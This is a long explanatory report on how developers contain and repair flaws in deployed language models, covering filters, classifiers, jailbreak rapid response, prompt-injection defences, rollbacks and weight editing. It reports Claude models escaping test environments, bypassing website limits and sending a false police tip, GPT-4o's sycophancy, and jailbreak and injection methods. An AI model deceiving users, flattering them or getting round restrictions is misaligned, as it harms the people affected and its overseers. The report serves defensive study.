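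In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some models, no external filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They acknowledge that the model in their proof may be contrived. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic problems that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. A related impossibility result applies to output filters, even ones with more computing power than the model, when the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognise. Both results concern filters without access to the model's internals, so they do not rule out monitors that read its activations.

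Failing prompts can exist and still be hard to find. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but encryption is useful because finding the key takes too long. Similar theorems limit what anyone can prove about ordinary programs, and maintainers still patch those successfully. NIST notes that Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method for finding failing prompts, and Vassilev's goal is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. The work of Wolf and colleagues gives more reason to worry that failing prompts are easy to find, because they built short ones that worked on a Llama 2 chat model, but that is evidence about one model from 2023. To learn how hard it is to find failing prompts for a current product, someone has to search for them.

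### Keeping an ability out of a model

Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not apply to something a model cannot do, so a developer may be able to avoid the problem by preventing the model from learning the ability, most simply by filtering the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text on biology topics that could help with weapons. The models had little knowledge of those topics, and their general abilities were unaffected. They were also resistant to further training meant to restore the knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. This is strong evidence that some dangerous knowledge can be separated from the rest.

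Filters can also work on individual tokens instead of whole documents, which lets a developer keep the harmless parts of a text. *DETER* (2026) summarises evidence that this gives a better balance between what a model loses and what it keeps, and that it works better as models get larger. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both harmful and legitimate uses. In such cases developers mostly care about what the model does for a given user, but filtering removes the knowledge for everyone.

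Another approach confines an ability to a small group of weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that this has an advantage over filtering, because one training run produces two models and the developer can offer the version with the dangerous ability only to trusted users. *DETER* tests a method that interrupts pretraining at intervals with updates that suppress the unwanted knowledge, without setting any weights aside. The aim is to make that knowledge harder to add later. All these methods have to begin before the model is finished, so when someone reports a flaw in an existing model, they are more useful for building its successor than for fixing it.

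In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI provided an unusually direct test on a large commercial model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the company's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as post-training increased. The company traced the rise to security material in general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it released and kept general coding tasks.

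Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, giving the model three attempts to produce a working exploit for each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

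The new training added 57.2 points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Most of the gain remained without the security material, which suggests that it came from better general programming ability. Knowledge of dangerous biology may be easier to remove because more of it is in recognisable documents. However, Moonshot made its cuts after Kimi K3 had been trained, so the comparison does not show what filtering from the start would have achieved.

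The released model was still strong at programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Measuring how much the cuts affected its programming ability would require the uncut version's score on the same test. Moonshot also aimed to limit the model's hacking ability rather than eliminate it. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

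### Naming the harmless requests a fix would refuse

Before choosing a repair, a developer can write down a rule that would eliminate the flaw, then list the harmless requests that a model following the rule would also have to refuse. If nobody can think of any after a serious attempt, the flaw is probably separable and worth trying to train away. If the list includes requests that customers make every day, the developer should expect to reduce the flaw but not eliminate it.

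| Flaw | Rule that would end it | Harmless request it would also block |
|---|---|---|
| Too many answers open with "Certainly" | Never open with that word | None of any importance |
| Prompt injection | Never act on instructions in a document | "Follow the setup steps in this file" |
| Help with hacking | Never look for exploitable bugs | "Check my code for holes before I release it" |
| Sycophancy | Never change an answer when a user objects | "You've got my start date wrong, please correct it" |
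| Confident falsehood | Never answer unless certain | "What's your best guess at what this error means?" |

The next step is to ask what information would distinguish each harmless request from its harmful counterpart, and whether the model has it. For the wrong start date, the right one may be in a document the model has already read, so better training could be enough. For the code check, the missing information is who owns the code, which the developer would have to get from outside the conversation, for example by verifying customers' identities. The harmless requests are also worth keeping as test cases, because the share that a repaired model refuses measures how much useful behavior was lost in the repair.

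## Containing the flaw with instructions, filters and limits on access

Retraining a model takes time, and a flaw can do harm in the meantime. Developers therefore begin with mitigations that leave the model's weights unchanged, such as revising its instructions, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting what it can access. The flaw remains in the model and reappears wherever a mitigation fails or doesn't apply.

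### Changing the system prompt

The quickest way to contain a flaw is to add a line to the system prompt, such as "check the facts before you change an answer a customer disputes". An operator can add or delete the line in minutes, and it shifts the probabilities of the words the model generates. It also adds a little computing to every request and can affect unrelated work, as Claude Code's instruction to keep replies short did.

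An instruction makes bad behaviour less likely, but nothing forces the model to follow it. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested one-line instructions as a baseline for a stronger method. The instruction "Generate safe responses" barely reduced toxic output, and a similar one against gender bias had little effect. For harmful requests, a simple instruction modestly lowered the success rate of attacks. These results probably understate what a good system prompt can do today, because the models tested were small (7 to 13 billion weights) and current models follow instructions better.

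An instruction that fails to eliminate a flaw usually still makes the bad answers rarer, so it is easy to mistake for a success. If the bad answers were already rare, a few good answers after adding the instruction are almost no evidence that the flaw is gone.

### A learned prefix as a patch

Arif and colleagues replaced the written instruction with numbers. A model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 2 7B). Their "policy patch" puts 50 extra lists in front of every request. These lists don't correspond to any words, because training sets their numbers directly while the model's weights stay frozen.

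The method needs a second, safer model to imitate. Ideally, training would find the prefix *P* that minimises the average of

KL(π<sub>safe</sub>(·|*x*) ‖ π<sub>flawed</sub>(·|*P*, *x*))

over many prompts *x*. Here π is a model's probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how far the flawed model's probabilities are from the safer model's. Outsiders often can't see those probabilities, so Arif and colleagues approximated this goal in two stages. They first trained the prefix to reproduce the safer model's answers, then trained it to favour those answers over the flawed model's own.

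On Llama 2 7B, the prefix took 1.7 hours to train, had about 0.003% as many parameters as the model, and added 2.5% overhead when the model ran. On 120 provocative prompts, each answered 25 times, the toxic rate fell from 100% to 43%. A common form of light fine-tuning reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but it needed about 200 times as many parameters and added 24% overhead. In a separate test on harmful requests, the patched models resisted attacks about as well as the safer model they imitated.

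As with a software patch, a vendor can send the prefix to customers as a small file, and customers can remove it if it causes trouble. But software maintainers routinely ship several fixes together, as Django did in February 2026, and the prefixes combine badly. When Arif and colleagues averaged a patch for toxicity with one for gender bias, the toxic rate went back to 100%. Putting one patch after the other gave 83%. The best result came from training a single prefix on toxicity and then on bias, with toxicity examples mixed into the second round, and even that raised the toxic rate from 43% to 58%. These figures give little support for their description of the patches as composable.

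The method also requires a safer model to imitate, so it cannot work if the flaw is new or every available model shares it. It fits best where a vendor has already fixed the flaw in a newer model and wants to help customers who still run the old one.

### Filters on requests, answers and activations

Safety classifiers work whether or not the main model follows its instructions. An input classifier checks a request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. A probe checks the model's activations. Each produces a score, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. Developers can change the threshold in minutes, but a new classifier needs new training data and testing.

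*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first large system of this kind, which came out in January 2025. Its developers wrote a "constitution" that defined forbidden and permitted categories of content. They used language models to generate training examples from it, then trained one classifier for inputs and one for outputs. To cover a new threat, they could change the constitution and generate new examples. People spent thousands of hours red-teaming the system, or deliberately trying to break it. The system added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

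Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to reduce both drawbacks. Their main classifier evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it, because an answer can look harmless by itself. In front of it they put a probe that calculates σ(*w*·*a* + *b*), where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open-weight model, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

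The probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the classifier, which uses more compute, and the system combines the two scores. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Red-teamers tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

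| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the clearest result. The 3.5% is relative to the earlier filter, so if that filter added about 23% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1%. The new design explains little of the fall in refusals from 0.38%, because the rebuilt version of the earlier design flagged only 0.073% of traffic.

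The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of their attacks got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, a system no more secure than that design would still have about a 12% chance of showing one or none. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the paid programme broke the two-classifier version, though with substantial effort and automated tools.

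Developers can more easily notice when a filter blocks harmless requests than when it lets dangerous answers through. Users complain about the blocked requests or report that the model has become less capable. Someone who gets a dangerous answer usually says nothing, so developers must search stored conversations for these misses or pay people to find them.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones (false positives). It therefore blocks 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 98% of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the filter classifies more than 99% of all requests correctly.

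In general, if *h* is the harmful share of requests, *c* the share of those the filter catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the innocent share of blocks is

(1 − *h*)*f* / ((1 − *h*)*f* + *hc*).

When *h* is tiny, false positives outnumber true positives unless *f* is tiny too. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change the 98%.

A developer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but the filter then misses more harmful requests. The first row below shows the filter just described, and the other two use invented figures to show how it might perform at higher thresholds.

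| Threshold | Harmful stopped | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Innocent share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 5,000 | 98% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 500 | 85% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 100 | 59% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 400 more harmless ones, or 20 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to low stops only nine more and blocks another 4,500, or 500 for each. The filter's safety margin is the extra harmless requests that a developer knowingly blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. A margin of 500 to one may be reasonable for requests for help with a biological weapon but would be absurd for rude jokes. Measuring the filter can't settle which margin is right, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful request compared with wrongly refusing a customer.

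The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate, or 500 flags per million requests. If 100 of each million requests were harmful and the system caught all of them, 400 of the 500 flags would still be mistakes. The share of harmful requests is unknown, so a low flag rate isn't enough to tell how many flags are correct.

Developers can also make false positives less disruptive. In a two-stage design, a false alarm from the first stage uses some computing but doesn't cause a refusal. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 passes flagged requests to an older model, so the user still gets an answer.

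### Rapid response to a new jailbreak

A filter's training examples may not include a jailbreak someone invents next month. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed accepting this and concentrating on speed. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Monitor the service and collect one or a few successful examples of the new jailbreak.
2. Have a language model describe the example's strategy and write variants that apply it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 for each strategy.
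3. Train the input classifier on the examples and variants together with harmless requests, then set its threshold so that it refuses no more than before.
4. Deploy the new classifier in front of the unchanged model.

They tested this on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models with six known jailbreak strategies. After the classifier had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies fell more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions it had not seen fell more than 15-fold. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. The number of variants mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote them.

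Peng and colleagues also had a model write text patterns to block, much like the forbidden patterns that failed to protect Electron in 2018. The patterns worked well against the same attacks, but did much worse than the trained classifier once the attacks changed. A list of patterns is easier for a reviewer to read, but it covers less of the jailbreak class (jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness in different wordings).

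The 15-fold figure is closer to what a developer should expect, and it may still be too optimistic. The researchers chose the altered attacks themselves, while a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it gets past the new filter. The procedure also can't start until the developer notices a successful jailbreak, and for some kinds of misuse one success may be enough to cause the harm.

### Limits on tools and privileges

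Instructions and filters are meant to keep the model from making a bad decision, while limits on its privileges reduce the damage when it makes one. An assistant that can read email but can't send it will not forward confidential files, even if an injected instruction fools it completely. An operator can often remove a tool or a password within minutes, but users immediately lose every feature that depends on it.

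*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective limit, a system called CaMeL that uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads untrusted material such as emails and extracts the values the program needs, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every action against the operator's rules.

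Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a report to the client named in meeting notes, and a stranger has added their address to the notes. The second model may well return the stranger's address. But the software records that the address came from the notes, so a rule can block sending the report there or require the user to approve it first. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of office and banking tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

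This kind of containment most resembles a software patch, because its rules are code that a reviewer can read and test. But someone has to write a rule for every sensitive action, and users who must approve too many actions will stop reading the requests. CaMeL also doesn't stop a lie in an email from ending up in a summary, since writing a summary breaks no rule.

Anthropic relied on access limits after its models broke into real systems during security exercises. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It also built a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The system blocks the suspect action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

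Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic imposed a broader limit in October, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam, but objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which was slower than cutting off access.

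The suspension works whether or not anyone understands why Claude worked around the restrictions. But it makes some tests less realistic, because Anthropic must replace live websites with copies or simulations. It also applies only to evaluations, and some of the incidents happened when staff were using Claude for their own work.

### Grok's image editing in January 2026

The restrictions on Grok, xAI's chatbot, covered only some of the routes to the model. In late 2025 users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, including at least 1.8 million that were probably sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) notes that simple requests were enough, so this was not a jailbreak. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok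 is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the company had removed the safeguards or never built them.

The first restriction limited who could use the feature. From 9 January, Grok replied on X that users needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. But the separate Grok app still let people generate images without subscribing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The second restriction came on 14 January, when X said it had "implemented technological measures" against editing real people into revealing clothing, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* quotes the statement, which refers specifically to the Grok account on X.

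The measures had a clear effect on Grok's images on X. AI Forensics found that the share showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the turn of the year to under 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall would reduce the number of images but not necessarily this share, so some filter was probably already working when X made its announcement.

The behaviour continued elsewhere. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and each other to the Grok chatbot, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the results, reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but samples this small would differ by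 that much about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. On 26 January, CBS News found that undressing people was still possible in the Grok app and on X.

Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every time. Other companies could already block these requests, so the gaps in Grok's restrictions reflect where xAI applied them more than the limits of the technology. Months later, Grok's website still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women, which disappeared only after journalists asked about them, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some may have been made before the restrictions, since a filter on new images does not remove those already online.

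Regulators have not yet decided whether X did enough. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British case was still open in mid-October, and in December Vergnolle described the European Commission's investigation as unresolved.

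## Rolling back or withdrawing a hosted model

If instructions, filters and access limits don't reduce a flaw enough, the developer can serve a different model. Rolling back to an earlier version is the closest the developer can come to undoing a bad update to a hosted model. The developer reloads the old weights without needing to know which of the new ones cause the flaw.

A rollback only works if an earlier version lacks the flaw, which should be the case when an update introduced it. The developer can check by running the same prompts on both versions and comparing how often the bad behaviour appears. A rollback doesn't help with flaws that every version has, such as vulnerability to prompt injection. An older model may even be easier to attack, because it missed any safety training its successor received.

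### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known rollback followed an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to the model in its first year. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model.

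OpenAI intended the April update to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning combines several such signals, and their relative weights determine which answers the model learns to prefer. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

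Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. A change that cuts the main signal's weight to 70% still leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.71 to 0.69. But two such changes together cut it to 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Testing each change separately would have missed this.

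The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' unease against favourable results. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

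*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a clearer warning than OpenAI's own account does. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. Four said that A/B testers were more likely to come back daily to the new version, which staff called HH.

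OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday, complaints and internal data had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

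Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback did not remove all of the sycophancy, because the restored version, a March release known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further.

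A programmer can often reverse the one code change that caused a fault and keep the rest of the release. OpenAI could not do this with GPT-4o, because the training that improved its coding and the training that encouraged flattery had changed the same set of weights. OpenAI could keep or discard a whole update, but keeping only the improvements would have required more training.

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases are not tied to one version of the model, so they do not show how much harm OpenAI would have prevented by rolling back to a version earlier than GG. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking.

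After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics were good. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022. In June 2026 OpenAI described a broader check, Deployment Simulation, which replays past conversations through a candidate model before release. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way and tracked only 20 categories of undesired behaviour, but it says the method could measure any property of a model in use. Replaying ordinary conversations should make it easier to catch a flaw like excessive flattery, which appears without an attacker, if someone thinks to measure it.

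### Applications tied to one version

Businesses that build products on a model usually have their software send it requests through an application programming interface (API). Many use version pinning, which means requesting a dated version that the developer does not change. They may have spent weeks adjusting prompts to that version, and their code may fail if a new version formats its answers differently.

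Pinning protects an application from bad updates, but it also keeps out repairs. A product pinned to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o would have avoided the sycophantic update of April 2025, but it would also have missed any improvement OpenAI made later. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but it lists two dated versions that will run in the API until 14 January 2027. Any flaw in those versions can therefore affect the products built on them for 11 months after the model's removal from ChatGPT.

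The alternative is an identifier that always points to the newest version. OpenAI offers one called chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, but recommends other models for production use. An application that uses chat-latest receives both repairs and new flaws automatically. Such an identifier can also leave outsiders with no lasting copy to study. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI never issued a dated version of the last GPT-4o used in ChatGPT and removed the moving identifier for it in February 2026. Outside researchers can no longer reproduce behavior reported in that version.

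When a developer withdraws a pinned version, every product built on it needs a replacement model. OpenAI shut off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 in the API on 23 October 2026, and *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) told readers that their integrations had to switch models. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching.

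Customers who have fine-tuned a model lose more, because their version shuts down with the model it came from. OpenAI will stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform on 6 January 2027, eight days before the last dated GPT-4o versions shut down. A company that has not trained a replacement by then will have to find another way to get the same behaviour.

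OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. The last dated GPT-4o versions are getting three months' notice. The safety exception lets the company withdraw a dangerous model quickly, but customers then have little or no time to test a substitute.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Withdrawal can also upset people who have become attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, and thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed the decision within days. Altman announced that GPT-4o was back for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal (Willison, 2025). He also called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on in their work (Platformer, *Three big lessons from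 the GPT-5 backlash*).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Some users said they were grieving. Others objected to losing the choice. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Although the group is small, the difference suggests that part of the anger came from how OpenAI removed the model.

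OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o in 2026, announcing on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that newer models offered the warmth users had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage is of all users, it understates the model's popularity among the paying users who could still select it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people a day. Some were already using the API to rebuild their chatbot outside ChatGPT.

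Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI also gave ordinary users more time in later retirements. Its *Model Release Notes* set a 90-day period for removing o3 from ChatGPT.

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each, so the total reflects the protesters' persistence more than the number of users who agreed. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% said that no other model was an adequate replacement.

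The campaign was still going in October 2026. By then, supporters were asking OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Publishing the weights would give supporters a permanent copy, and OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model. GPT-5.6 later attracted similar loyalty. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes users mourning that model in November and calling its replacement inferior.

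Protests are a particular problem when the flaw is one like sycophancy, because some users like the flawed behaviour. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, yet it kept GPT-4o available for another six months after the first protest. But many objections were practical, and people who relied on the chatbot for support could suffer a real loss when it disappeared. Longer notice and a tested replacement would address some of these complaints without keeping the old model indefinitely.

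### Rolling back, routing or switching off

Routing sends some requests to a different model and leaves the rest with the current one. To contain a dangerous ability while letting most users keep the better model, a developer can have a classifier send risky requests to a weaker one, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Routing can reduce harm only if the classifier recognises the risky requests and the weaker model does less damage with them. Suppose the classifier catches a share *c* of those requests, and the weaker model does a fraction *r* of the harm that the current one would. The share of the original harm that remains is

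1 − *c*(1 − *r*).

If *c* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.2, 28% of the harm remains. Rolling back to a version that does half as much harm would leave 50%, so routing would be better. But if the previous version is free of the flaw, rollback leaves none of the harm and doesn't depend on a classifier. Routing is useless when the weaker model can do the same damage, because *r* is then 1. This was the case for the demonstrations in the Fable 5 jailbreak report.

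The other model does not have to be weaker. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This kept GPT-4o available while moving some of the conversations where flattery could do the most harm. Wu found that about 8% of the posts clear enough to analyse were mainly about routing and similar interventions, and that users often complained of worse or more rigid answers. Routing is less suited to preventing sycophancy than to handling requests for weapons, because flattery can appear in almost any conversation, including one about a business plan.

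Switching off the model is the surest way to stop harm through the developer's own service, but also the most disruptive. It makes sense when a single failure could be catastrophic, no earlier version is safe, and nobody can reliably separate risky requests from safe ones. In 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, a leading commercial model.

| Response | Main reason to choose it | Harm that can remain | Main cost |
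|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | An update introduced the flaw | Anything the older version also does | All users lose the update's improvements |
| Route to a weaker model | A classifier can recognise risky requests | Missed requests, and whatever the weaker model can still do | Some harmless requests get worse answers |
| Switch off | Even rare failures are unacceptable | Harm through copies outside the service | Every user and dependent product loses the model |

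Pinned versions complicate all three responses. A developer that rolls back or reroutes its chatbot may leave the flawed version running in the API, where other companies' products still call it. The responder therefore needs a list of every route to the flawed version, and must decide for each whether the danger justifies breaking the products that depend on it.

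## Editing particular weights

A weight edit changes selected weights directly, without ordinary training, whereas a rollback replaces the whole set, including the parts that worked. Weight editing is the closest technical counterpart to a code patch, and researchers have developed it furthest for correcting single facts, such as a wrong date or an outdated job title.

### Where a model looks up a fact

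In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, that recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location. They ran each prompt three times. In the first run, which was normal, the model answered "Seattle". In the second, they added noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving that answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one intermediate result from the normal run. If the model then answered "Seattle" again, that result carried information it needed.

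Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a middle-layer result at the last token of the subject's name recovered much of the lost probability. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and little from the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

### Deriving the update

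Meng and colleagues treat one weight matrix *W* in a feed-forward layer as a memory. The layer's input is a key *k*, a list of numbers that represents the subject. Its output *Wk* is a value *v*, which represents what the model recalls about that subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), stores a new fact in three steps:

1. Find the key *k*\* by averaging the layer's inputs over several texts that end with the subject's name.
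2. Search for a value *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs it.
3. Replace *W* with a matrix *W*′ that satisfies *W*′*k*\* = *v*\* and disturbs the other memories as little as possible.

For the third step, let the columns of *K* be the existing keys and the columns of *V* their values. ROME assumes that *W* already minimises the total squared error ‖*WK* − *V*‖², which means that *WKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ. The superscript ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The new matrix must minimise the same error while also satisfying *W*′*k*\* = *v*\*. The standard method for minimising under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, gives

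*W*′*KK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*\*ᵀ,

where Λ is a column of numbers still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing *C* for *KK*ᵀ, gives (*W*′ − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*\*ᵀ, and so

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ,

where *C*⁻¹ is the inverse of *C*. Multiplying both sides by *k*\* and setting the result equal to *v*\* gives Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*). The complete update is therefore

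*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

*v*\* − *Wk*\* is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer now produces. *C* measures how strongly the layer's usual keys point in each direction. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from Wikipedia text.

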